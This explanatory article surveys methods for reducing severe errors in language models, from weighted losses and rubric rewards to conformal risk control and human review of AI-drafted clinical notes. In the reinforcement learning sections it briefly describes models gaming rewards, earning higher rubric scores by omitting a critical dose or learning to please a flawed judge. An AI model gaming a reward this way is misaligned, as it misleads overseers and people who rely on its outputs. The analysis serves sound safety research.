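Headings improved most: the plain model recovered 21% of them and the weighted model 68%. Part of this gain probably comes from learning the annotators' format, since the earlier error analysis showed that models often kept a heading's number but put it in the wrong field. The test had only about 100 headings, so at most about 50 changed from wrong to right, while the number of fully correct instructions rose by 94. Headings can therefore explain at most about half of that improvement.

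Weighted training also raised AR-Geo from 0.041 to 0.648 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.057 to 0.697 for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model was also fine-tuned without the weighting for comparison, so these results show that fine-tuning helps on this task, but not whether the weighting contributes.

### What examples in the prompt can do

For Qwen3-8B, plain fine-tuning was barely better than a good prompt. Chang and colleagues also tried four prompts on four models without fine-tuning, including Qwen3-8B, and the table gives the averages.

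| Prompt | AR-Geo | Conditions recovered | Critical values recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.319 | 19% | 38% |
| With rules | 0.421 | 40% | 54% |
| With worked examples | 0.638 | 59% | 83% |
| With rules and examples | 0.598 | 54% | 83% |

Worked examples doubled the AR-Geo score without any training, and adding rules to them lowered it slightly. With both examples and rules, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.707, higher than any of the fine-tuned models. A developer should therefore try examples first. Fine-tuning still makes sense for someone who needs a small model to run on local hardware, since the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B came fairly close.

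### When more accurate ratings include more dangerous mistakes

For the readback task, in which a model rates the risk of a pilot's mistakes, Chang and colleagues gave the risk level in the model's answer a weight of 2, the type of error 1.5 and the written explanation 0.5. They then multiplied all the weights in an example by 2 if the readback contained an extreme error, by 1.5 for a critical error, by 1 for a high-risk error and by 0.7 if the readback was correct.

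Multipliers like these work only if the weighted loss averages over several examples. With only one example, the multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out.

A dangerous downgrade is a rating below the true risk level. The table compares the untrained models with the fine-tuned ones.

| Model | Right risk level, before | After | Dangerous downgrade rate, before | After |
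|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% | 93.0% | 0.240 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 90.6% | 0.157 | 0.083 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.4% | 93.6% | 0.031 | 0.080 |

Training made Llama far more accurate, but its downgrade rate, the share of readbacks it rated too low, more than doubled. Before training, it rated about 725 of the 1,000 readbacks too high, so there were only about 275 it could have rated too low. Training removed nearly all of the ratings that were too high, and most of the remaining mistakes were ratings that were too low, which are the dangerous ones.

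Llama's two figures after training can't both be right as defined, though. A downgrade rate of 0.080 means 80 ratings were too low, but 93.6% accuracy means only 64 were wrong. The rate may instead be a share of the 700 dangerous readbacks, in which case 56 ratings would be too low.

Even if all 64 wrong ratings were too low, training would have added 33 downgrades and removed 725 excessive ratings. The trained model would then be better unless a downgrade is more than about 22 times as bad as an excessive rating. In air traffic control it could easily be that bad, so whoever uses the model has to judge how much worse a downgrade is and can't rely on the accuracy figure alone.

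None of the three models had a plain-loss version here either, so the effect of the loss weights is unknown. Prompting reduced downgrades surprisingly well. Across four models without fine-tuning, rules and examples in the prompt cut the average downgrade rate from 0.191 to 0.054, slightly below that of any fine-tuned model, but the prompted models gave the right risk level only 65% of the time. Asking for brief reasoning along with the examples didn't help, as the downgrade rate was 0.143 with reasoning and 0.125 without it.

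Prompting helped partly by making the model warn more often. The rules and examples that cut gpt-4o-mini's downgrades also raised the share of readbacks it rated too high, from at most 6% to as much as 41%.

### Giving whole examples more weight

Marking every critical detail in the training data is slow. It is faster to weight each example as a whole by how serious the situation is. Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026) tried this in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, with ten small language models and 32,000 pairs of patients' questions and professionals' answers.

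A classifier estimated the probability that each question was non-critical, neutral or critical. The weight of the example was then

w = α × P(non-critical) + β × P(neutral) + γ × P(critical)

All ten models scored highest with balanced weights (0.5, 1 and 1.5), rather than mild ones (0.75, 1 and 1.25) or strong ones (0.25, 1 and 1.75). AraGPT2-Medium, for example, scored 60.1% with the plain loss and 67.2% with the balanced weights.

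The weights probably did not cause a seven-point gain. The classifier was right only about 52% of the time, and its probabilities were often close together. A question about a lump in the neck got 32%, 32% and 36%, for a balanced weight of 1.02. A question about inflamed gums got 37%, 35% and 28%, for a weight of 0.96. If these examples are typical, the training hardly distinguished between serious and trivial questions.

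The pattern across settings is also odd. AraGPT2-Medium scored 60.5% with mild weights and 60.6% with strong ones, so the large gain appeared only at the setting between them. Moderate weights may be best, but a difference in how the runs went seems at least as likely an explanation. Alansary and colleagues also don't name the metric behind the percentages or report results for critical questions separately, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models made fewer dangerous errors.

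Even with perfect labels, this method would give every word of an answer to a critical question the same extra weight, whether the word is part of the greeting or the dose.

### Teaching a model that 6 is closer to 5 than 9 is

Numbers offer a way to distinguish between wrong answers without asking experts to grade them. If the right digit is 5, plain cross-entropy penalizes a 6 and a 9 equally. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2025), in *Regress, Don’t Guess*, add a *number token loss* that grows with the numerical distance. In one version, with p(v) as the model's probability for digit v, the addition is

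penalty = Σ p(v) × |v − correct digit|

If the correct digit is 5 and a model assigns 60% probability to 5 and 40% to 6, the penalty is 0.4. If it assigns the 40% to 9 instead, the penalty is 1.6.

*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes another version, which squares the difference between the correct value and the model's average prediction. This can fail when, for example, the correct digit is 5 and the model gives 4 and 6 a probability of one half each. Its average prediction is 5, so it gets no penalty, even though it will never write 5.

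Zausinger and colleagues report that the number token loss matched a model component built for predicting quantities, and that it improved results in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The loss is useful when a close answer is almost as good as an exact one, as in estimating a temperature.

Numerical distance is a poor guide to consequence in many other cases. The call signs BAW123 and BAW132 are nine apart, but confusing them sends an instruction to the wrong aircraft. Headings of 359 and 001 degrees differ by 358 numerically but are two degrees apart in direction. A loss computed only on digits has no direct penalty for confusing "daily" with "weekly", or for dropping the decimal point in "5.0 mg" to give "50 mg".

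Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, found problems with using numerical distance in the loss even in mathematics, where distance ought to matter most. They note that digits often serve as symbols, for example in dates, addresses and serial numbers. Their own loss concentrates probability on the correct digit and ignores how far away the wrong ones are. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised average accuracy on seven mathematical tests from 52.9% to 55.1%. Adding numerical distance to the loss lowered that to 54.3%.

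In a test on school mathematics problems, the number token loss reduced the average error in every digit position measured, from the ones to the ten thousands. But the average error of the whole number, on a logarithmic scale, rose from 0.72 to 0.78, so a loss that works digit by digit can reduce the error in each digit without making the whole number more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also give digits in higher places more weight, using 1 for the ones digit, 3 for the tens and 5 for the hundreds. This is closer to weighting by consequence, since a wrong hundreds digit usually does more damage than a wrong ones digit. The change raised accuracy on mathematical problems only from 55.1% to 55.4%, but accuracy counts every wrong answer equally, so it is a weak test of whether large errors became rarer.

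### Rewarding what the model writes

All these methods train a model to imitate a correct text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward is the negative of the loss from an answer's errors, maximizing the average reward is the same as minimizing the expected loss. If the correct text says "weekly", the scorer can also penalize "daily" heavily and accept "every week", which a token weight can't do.

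A single score for a long answer doesn't show which word was wrong. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (2024) rewards individual tokens instead. A model called xCOMET marks the errors in a translation and grades their severity, and each token's reward depends on the grade of the passage it belongs to. This produced better translations than one score per sentence, according to both automatic metrics and human raters. However, the severity grades measure translation quality, and a model trained on them learns to avoid the errors that xCOMET grades as severe.

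For open-ended answers, a rubric can serve as the reward. HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth from −10 to 10 points. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn. Negative points can penalize a dangerous statement, whereas positive points can only withhold credit when a good statement is missing.

Negative points can also reward a model for omitting the critical detail. Suppose a rubric on methotrexate has 20 positive points and deducts 10 for advice to take the drug daily. An answer that earns 18 points but says "daily" scores 8/20, or 0.40. An answer that says nothing about dosing and earns 10 points scores 0.50. Reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes, so a training rubric needs to award points for the right frequency as well as deduct them for the wrong one.

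Gunjal and colleagues tested rubric training in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, models trained with rubrics scored up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a single overall rating from a judge. The best version let the judge decide how to weigh the criteria instead of combining them with fixed weights. The study is good evidence for spelling out what an answer needs, but not for any particular set of weights.

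*Risk-averse fine-tuning* focuses on the worst outcomes, usually by minimizing the *conditional value at risk*, the average loss among the worst few percent of outputs. In the earlier comparison of systems A and B, every error had a loss of 1 except for one by B with a loss of 1,000, which made B's average loss about 10 times A's. Among the worst 1% of each system's 1,000 outputs, A's average loss is 1 and B's is (1,000 + 9)/10, or about 101, nearly all of it from the one rare error.

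Chaudhary and colleagues used this target in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2024) and reduced the most toxic outputs of small models while keeping the text usable. The method depends on the scorer, and toxicity is easier to score than a wrong dose. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous and a model judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 1,000 answers, the ones with the worst scores will be about ten false alarms and one real error, and training on them will mostly teach the model to get better scores from the judge.

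Rare errors are also hard to correct with reinforcement learning. If a model writes "daily" for "weekly" once in 10,000 answers, a training run with 50,000 answers will contain only about five such errors to penalize. With a weighted loss, the model learns from every correct "weekly" in the training data, so it doesn't have to make the mistake first. Developers who use rewards can compensate by training on questions where errors are common.

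### Whether weights wear off

Weighted losses may lose their effect when training is long. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with loss weights that made images of one animal count up to 256 times as much as images of the other. Early in training, the loss weights changed how many test images a network classified as dogs. After enough training, networks with very different loss weights behaved almost identically.

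Suppose a program gives each readback a suspicion score and flags everything above a boundary, b. In the training data, the most suspicious harmless readback scores 2 and the least suspicious dangerous one scores 5, so any value of b between 2 and 5 separates the two groups perfectly.

With a loss like cross-entropy, the penalty for a correctly sorted example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary. If k is how steeply the program's confidence rises with distance, and a dangerous example has weight w, the loss is roughly

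e^(−k(b − 2)) + w × e^(−k(5 − b))

The boundary that minimizes it is

b = 3.5 − ln(w) / 2k

Without weights, ln(w) is zero and the boundary is halfway between the two examples. A weight of 10 lowers the boundary, so the program flags more readbacks. But once the program sorts everything correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by raising k, which reduces the effect of the weight.

| Steepness (k) | Boundary with no weight | Boundary with a weight of 10 |
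|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 3.50 | 3.38 |
| 100 | 3.50 | 3.49 |

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in terms of copies. Giving an example a weight of 10 is like including it ten times. All ten copies are in the same place, so the boundary halfway between the groups doesn't move.

They blame the loss's exponential decay and propose a loss that shrinks more slowly. If the penalty in the example were 1 divided by k times the distance, a weight of 10 would put the boundary at 2.72 for any k. On image data, models trained with their weighted loss were up to 9% more accurate than models trained with weighted cross-entropy.

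Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, in simple models, importance weights change how fast a model learns but not the solution it reaches, provided that it can classify all its training data correctly. If it can't, the weights affect which mistakes it makes. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites a consistent finding that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

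Learning speed can matter a great deal in practice because fine-tuning is short. Developers usually fine-tune BERT, an early language model, for three or four passes through the data, but Byrd and Lipton found that it took over 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. The weighted air traffic model had only three passes. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the early benefit of weighting with handwritten digits, using 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of two others. The unweighted network took 183 steps to tell the two rare digits apart, while the weighted one could tell all four digits apart by about step 70.

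A developer who trains for longer can keep the effect in other ways. In Byrd and Lipton's tests, a penalty on large parameters preserved some of it, though the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty as well as on the example weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. Leaving out some examples of the common class had a lasting effect where weighting failed.

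Predicting the next word also differs from classifying images because several words can correctly follow the same text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives the example "She is excellent at her role as a", where the next word could be "doctor" or "lawyer". A model can't predict both with certainty, so results about data with one correct label per example don't carry over directly.

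Part of the objection still holds, however. Suppose that "weekly" follows a certain phrase in 90% of the training texts and "daily" in 10%. If both words have a weight of 10, the best prediction is still 90% and 10%, because multiplying the loss at that position by ten doesn't move its minimum. Raising both weights equally helps only while the model is still learning or when it lacks the capacity to get everything right. If "weekly" had a weight of 10 and "daily" a weight of 1, the best prediction would shift to 99% and 1%, however long the training lasted. This would be a mistake if the 10% were texts about cancer patients for whom "daily" was correct.

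*Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) provides some evidence that token weights matter in language models. It varied how much the words of the prompt count in training relative to the words of the answer, and found a significant effect when the answers were short. It attributed this effect to a balance between two side effects that limit how closely the model fits its examples. A weight can therefore improve a model for reasons unrelated to how important the weighted words are.

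### Over-warning

Weights that favor one answer over another make a model give that answer more often. Suppose a certain kind of readback is dangerous 10% of the time. If dangerous examples have w times the weight of harmless ones, the probability of danger that minimizes the weighted loss is

0.10w / (0.10w + 0.90)

With a weight of 10, this is 53%, so the model will classify all such readbacks as dangerous, and nine out of ten warnings will be false. That policy is right if missing a dangerous readback is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not if somebody chose the weight because it gave the best test score.

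The 53% is also no longer a probability. If a controller's software treats it as one and then applies its own rule that a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, it counts the greater harm of a miss twice and will sound an alarm when the true chance of danger is only 1%. A developer should account for that harm in either the training or the decision rule, not both. The decision rule is easier to change later.

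Too many warnings can eventually cause the errors they were supposed to prevent, because people who hear many false alarms may stop paying attention to warnings. The same applies to a health assistant that adds "ask your doctor" to every answer.

### A wrong sign in the reward

The code that calculates a reward can itself contain a small, critical error. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI describe a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. As a result, the model learned to write the text people would rate lowest instead of text they would rate highly.

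The bug reversed both the reward and a penalty that keeps the model's writing natural, so the output was fluent. A reversed reward alone would normally lead to gibberish, which is easy to notice. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

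The more heavily a reward punishes the worst errors, the more harm a reversed sign can do, because the model is then rewarded most for those errors. Developers can catch a reversed sign before training by scoring a few pairs of answers whose order is beyond doubt, such as "10 mg once weekly" and "10 mg once daily" for arthritis, and checking that the right answer gets the higher reward. Having people read samples during training, with a rule for when to stop the run, protects against mistakes that this check misses.

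### Whether the lesson carries over to other details

A developer can weight only the details that somebody has thought to list. There is little evidence that a model trained on altitudes and runways becomes more careful with doses too, though that would be far more useful.

Chang and colleagues sketch how their method could apply to medicine and to commands for self-driving cars, but did not test a trained model in either field. Zheng and colleagues expect better training on digits to help a model write the right number, but not to improve its arithmetic or its handling of units.

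Even within air traffic control, the trained models still had trouble with conditions such as "after passing ALPHA". Chang and colleagues say the models tend to treat these as additions to an instruction rather than as requirements. Their description of which details had high, medium or low weights in the first task does not mention conditions. The training data for readbacks also contained relatively few conditions, so either the weights or the shortage of examples could be responsible.

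A program can find some critical details without being given a list of them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) replaces one token at a time in a correct solution and checks whether the final answer is still right. Changing "calculate" to "determine" leaves the answer right, so "calculate" isn't critical. If changing "consider" to "break" makes the answer wrong, "consider" is critical. Training then concentrates on the critical tokens.

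This works for mathematics because a program can check the final answer. But if "weekly" is changed to "daily" in a patient leaflet, a program can't detect the error unless it was given the correct dose. The method also finds the words that matter for reaching an answer, which may not be the ones that matter to a person who acts on the answer.

An experiment could test whether carefulness with some details transfers to others. Researchers would train one model with a plain loss and another with extra weight on altitudes and runways, using the same examples and number of passes, and repeat each training run several times. They would compare the two on details that had no extra weight, such as conditions, and on pairs of prescriptions that differ only in the dose or frequency. Until someone has done this, a developer should assume that a model has learned to be careful only with the details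 that had extra weight, and test it separately on any others that matter.

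## Checking outputs in use

Even a well-trained model makes some dangerous errors, and checking every line it writes usually costs too much. Let p be the probability that a line contains an error, c the cost of that error if nobody catches it, and r the cost of a check. A check that catches every error is worth making when

p × c > r

Suppose a check costs $1. A line with a drug dose has a 0.2% chance of an error that would cost $5,000, so its expected loss is 0.002 × $5,000 = $10, and somebody should check it. A stylistic choice is 50 times as likely to be a mistake, at 10%, but the mistake would cost only $2. Its expected loss is $0.20, which is less than the cost of the check, so checking it would waste time.

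Real reviewers miss errors. If a reviewer catches a share d of them, the check is worth making when d × p × c > r. For the dose line, the reviewer must catch more than 10% of errors. A reviewer who catches 30% is therefore worth using, but the remaining expected loss is 7, which may be far too much.

The model's own confidence is a poor source for p. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, but their average error ranged from 3% on one dataset to 80% on another, and they were most overconfident where they did worst. Error rates people have measured on similar lines are safer to use, and they can be rough. The estimate for the dose line, for example, would have to be ten times too high before the decision changed.

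Staff who can't check everything that passes the rule should start with the lines that have the highest expected loss per minute of checking. Severity grades work well for this sorting, as the semCER test showed.

### Setting a cutoff from past cases

The rule needs a probability for every line, but the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) needs only past cases and a limit on the average loss. A hypothetical hospital that uses a model to write letters to patients could apply it in five steps.

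1. Collect past letters whose errors are known. The hospital has 999.
2. Have a program give each letter a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Staff will review letters that score above some cutoff and send the rest as they are.
3. Set the loss for each letter. Here a minor error costs 1, a severe one costs 100, and no letter has more than one error. The loss is zero if staff review the letter, assuming that they catch everything.
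4. Choose a limit on the average loss, such as 0.5 per letter.
5. Try different cutoffs on the past letters, and use the one with the least review that still satisfies

(total past loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Here n is the number of past letters and B is the largest loss a letter could cause, which is 100.

| Staff review scores of at least | Share reviewed | Minor errors sent | Severe errors sent | Total loss | (Total loss + 100) / 1,000 |
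|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5% | 60 | 6 | 660 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 12% | 50 | 4 | 450 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 25% | 35 | 2 | 235 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 50% | 15 | 1 | 115 | 0.22 |

The hospital would review letters that score 40 or more. With a cutoff of 60, the past letters alone average 0.45, which is under the limit, but the added 100 puts the result over it.

That 100 stands for the unknown loss on the next letter. If the next letter comes from the same source as the old ones, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its expected loss is the average over all of them. Using the largest possible value for the unknown loss keeps the estimate safe.

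Severity affects only the third step. If every error had a severity of 1, the same procedure would limit the plain error rate. The guarantee holds even if the suspicion score is bad, but the hospital then has to review more letters.

A high maximum cost requires a lot of data. Even if the past letters contain no errors, B/(n + 1) can't exceed the limit, where B is the maximum cost and n is the number of letters. With a maximum cost of 5,000 and a limit of 0.5, that takes at least 9,999 letters. With fewer, the method sends everything to review. Dividing all the costs by the largest one, as *CHOIR* (2026) does in a study of crash injuries, doesn't reduce this number, because the limit shrinks by the same factor.

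There is also a minimum amount of review that no amount of data can remove. Kotte shows that if the average loss without review is μ and the largest possible loss is M, then keeping the average loss of the unreviewed outputs under a limit α means holding back at least

(μ − α) / (M − α)

of all outputs. For the dose lines, with an average loss of 10, a maximum of 5,000 and a limit of 1, this is 9/4,999, or 0.18%. But only a program that knew exactly which lines were wrong could get by with so little. With a score that carries no information, staff would have to review every line.

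*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applied risk control to a choice between two ways of answering, one chosen for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators had graded the severity of harm in each answer from 0 to 3. Used alone, the helpful option averaged 0.68 points higher in severity than the safer answer. The combined system stayed under a limit of 0.30 and kept 63% of the helpfulness, but it had to use the safe option for about 72% of queries.

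Weighting errors by harm can affect how much review is needed more than it affects which method ranks best. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared several ways of estimating confidence in answers about medical images, first weighting all errors equally and then using weights of 1, 3 and 9 for low, moderate and high harm. The ranking of the methods hardly changed. On one dataset, however, the steeper weights roughly halved the share of answers that could go out unreviewed within a 20% error limit, even with a perfectly chosen cutoff. On another dataset, that share rose slightly.

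The guarantee depends on two assumptions that can easily fail in a hospital. The first is that new letters resemble the old ones, which a new ward, drug or version of the model can change. When Kotte applied cutoffs from one dataset to another, the loss exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. The second is that more review never increases the loss. It can if reviewers sometimes spoil correct text, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss may then come arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest assigning each cutoff the highest loss found at that cutoff or any stricter one, but this works well only if increases are rare.

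### Why an average limit can allow a disaster

A limit on the average loss treats one loss of 5,000 the same as 5,000 losses of 1. Suppose one system makes an error with a loss of 1 in every second letter, and another makes an error with a loss of 5,000 in one letter out of 10,000. Both average 0.5 per letter and meet the hospital's limit, but in a million letters the second system makes about 100 potentially fatal errors.

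*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to the conditional value at risk, the tail average that risk-averse fine-tuning minimizes. The first system's average loss on its worst 1% of letters is 1. The second system's worst 100 letters out of 10,000 include one loss of 5,000, so their average loss is 50. Only the first system would meet a limit of 5 on this tail average.

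A limit on the tail average still wouldn't rule out disasters. A system that made the 5,000-unit error once in 100,000 letters would have a tail average of exactly 5 and pass a limit of 5. When disasters are much rarer than 1 in 100 and other losses are negligible, the worst 1% of letters contains every disaster, so its average loss is 100 times the overall average. A tail limit of 5 is then equivalent to a limit of 0.05 on the overall average, and it needs about 100,000 past letters. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that the events that determine the tail average are the ones people observe least often.

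A separate limit on severe errors is easier to explain. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) sets a 1% limit on severe errors in clinical actions. When the researchers halved or doubled the penalty for severe errors, the method with the limit still made no more severe errors on average than the version without it. Like a gate, such a limit requires a definition of "severe" but no numerical penalty. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 past cases, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999.

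An average lets good results offset bad ones, so it can hide one dangerous substitution in a list of ten drugs. *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation* (2026) handles this by averaging only the worst mismatches in each patient's list. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, controls invented content and omissions separately, so a low rate of one can't make up for a high rate of the other.

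Before reducing review, a hospital should count the severe errors in its past data. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) warns that the data can be insufficient to support a setting with little review, even when the overall figures look acceptable, because the same few serious cases must be used to adjust the method, set the cutoff and test it. The audit also counts urgent flags as human review. A vendor who counted them as automated work would make the system look cheaper to run than it is.

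### Checks that need no severity estimate

Some checks stop a wrong detail without anyone estimating how bad it is.

| Check | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Dose limits | Software rejects a dose outside a set range | A dose in range but wrong for this patient |
| Typed units | Software stores a unit with every number and refuses to mix them | A number with the wrong unit attached from the start |
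| Machine-checked proof | A program verifies every logical step | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Spoken readback | The listener repeats the instruction and the speaker compares | An instruction that was wrong when first spoken |
| Confirmation | Software asks before it does something irreversible | A user who clicks "yes" out of habit |

The details of a check decide whether it works. For methotrexate, a limit on the size of a single dose would let "10 mg daily" through, because 10 mg is a normal dose. A limit on the weekly total would catch the resulting 70 mg, but the software would also have to take the diagnosis into account, since some cancer patients correctly take more. And if the right dose for a patient with weak kidneys is 5 mg once a week, "10 mg once weekly" is still within both limits.

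Typed units might not have saved the Mars Climate Orbiter. If the navigation software alone had used them, it would have followed the specification, labeled every number in the file as newton-seconds, and worked with values that were too small. The program that produced the file would also have had to attach the unit when it calculated each number. The navigation software could then have converted the numbers or refused the file.

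A proof checker would catch a wrong sign that broke a step, such as the one in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. But if the wrong sign is in the theorem's statement, the checker may accept a valid proof of something the author didn't mean to claim. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

Confirmation matters most for AI agents that run commands on a computer. For example, an agent might try to delete a folder of temporary files with `rm -rf /home/ana/build` but write `rm -rf /home/ana /build`. The extra space turns one path into two, so the command deletes everything in Ana's home folder. Ana would probably miss the space if a prompt repeated the command and asked "Are you sure?", but she would be much more likely to catch the mistake if it said "This will delete 48,212 files, including your photos."

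Making the action reversible can be better still. Suppose the agent makes this slip once in 1,000 deletions and the lost files are worth $10,000. The expected loss is $10 per deletion, so a confirmation that costs $1 is worthwhile. If the agent instead moves files to a trash folder and restoring them costs $20, the expected loss falls to $0.02 per deletion, and the confirmation is no longer worthwhile.

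These checks still require some judgment about consequences. Someone decided that doses need limits and that deleting files needs a confirmation, while adjectives need neither. But deciding once for each type of detail is easier than grading thousands of separate errors.

### What human reviewers catch

For everything else, organizations usually rely on a person to read the output. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomized trial at a pediatric emergency department that analyzed 117 children. Staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates for 59 of them. For the other 58, an open-weight model drafted the documents and doctors reviewed them.

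The doctors removed 18 of the 22 statements (82%) that the model had added without support in the record, but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%). The counts are small, with 95% confidence intervals of about 60% to 95% and 11% to 50%, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

A wrongly expanded abbreviation is probably harder to notice than an unsupported addition, because an addition makes the reader wonder where it came from, while a wrong expansion replaces something that was in the record. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and each reads naturally in some sentences. To check the expansion, the reader has to go back to the original note and work out which one its writer meant.

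The trial is evidence that reviewers miss errors, but not that those errors did harm. The raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the 117 final records, so the 16 wrong expansions that got through were apparently mild. But with only 58 AI-drafted cases, the true rate of serious discrepancies could still be as high as 5%. The trial took place at a single center and did not follow the children's health after discharge.

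The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so a hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have concluded that most drafts were carefully reviewed. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to find what reviewers missed. The hospital could also measure its own value of d for each type of error by planting a few harmless test errors in drafts and removing them before the documents go out.

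Reviewers' detection rates vary a great deal between tasks. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* cites a study in which senior radiologists found 89% of errors in general radiology reports. In another study it cites, human readers found only 33% to 69% of factual errors in reports on head scans, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, found 89%. These figures don't include false alarms.

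A person and a program together should catch more errors than either alone. If a doctor misses 73% of wrong expansions, a program misses 11%, and their misses are independent, together they miss about 8%. Their misses may well not be independent, because a language model probably also assigns a high probability to an expansion that sounds natural to a doctor.

Review can improve a text overall and still remove correct details. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small Japanese trial, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians write discharge documents for six simulated eye patients. LLM drafts that physicians had edited scored higher in most areas than documents they wrote from scratch, and unedited drafts scored lowest. Editing a draft was not significantly faster than writing from scratch. In a South Korean study summarized by JUCM, an urgent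 care journal, edited emergency notes also scored higher than notes doctors wrote without the AI assistant, but they were less complete than the AI drafts the doctors had started from (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5). The difference is small, but it suggests that more review can do harm.

Requiring review doesn't guarantee that it happens. Fortune (2025) reports that a false diagnosis from an AI tool ended up in a British patient's record, although a clinician was supposed to review its output first. An evaluator who relies on later review to catch severe errors should assume that it catches none in the outputs people skip.

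### Alerts that people dismiss

Hospital prescribing software warns clinicians about doses and drug interactions, and they often dismiss the warnings. The share they dismiss, the *override rate*, is a common measure of whether the warnings work, but it doesn't show whether clinicians dismissed them through good judgment or inattention.

Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if one dismisses far more correct warnings. Suppose each gets 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are correct, and clinicians override 950, or 95%. In the first hospital, they follow exactly the 50 correct warnings. In the second, they follow 50 at random, so they act on only two or three correct ones and dismiss about 47.

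Separating the two requires someone to judge each decision. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* did this for a language model that advised clinicians and marked its most serious alerts in red. For each red alert, the researchers recorded whether the advice was good and whether the clinician followed it fully, partly or not at all. An expert panel then judged whether the clinician's decision was justified. This makes it possible to count how often clinicians dismissed good advice about a serious problem without a good reason, which is the outcome that matters most.

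The review rule also applies to alerts, with r as the burden of the interruption. If a warning is right once in 1,000 times and prevents a loss of 100 when it is, its expected benefit is 0.1, which is probably less than r. Removing it would also make the remaining warnings more effective if clinicians pay more attention when there are fewer. However, software that interrupts only for the most severe errors needs reliable severity grades, because it won't show an alert for a dangerous error that is graded too low.

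### Reporting errors afterward

Some errors will get past every check, and an organization learns about them only if someone notices and reports them. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, looked into *AI scribes*, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. According to *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026), 27 such tools are in use in the National Health Service (NHS) in England, and the regulator has not classified them as medical devices.

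One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told the opposite. Another scribe replaced a drug with one that had a similar name. A third recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. In another case, the summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

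Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) reports that several patients found errors that the professionals had missed. One of these patients was a healthcare professional and recognized a misdiagnosis in a summary. Most patients are less likely to spot such an error, and many don't know they should look. Of the 2,795 poll respondents who had had a recent appointment, nearly 90% were not aware of an AI scribe being used, though many of those appointments may not have involved one.

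The accounts came from 44 people who chose to share them, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. To find out, a hospital would have to grade both kinds of notes on the same scale.

In the United States, the patient safety nonprofit ECRI has expanded its Problem Reporting Network, which dates from 1972, to cover AI errors. The network accepts reports of errors that reached a patient and errors that someone caught first, and ECRI's experts investigate each report. ECRI points out that no central system in health care tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients.

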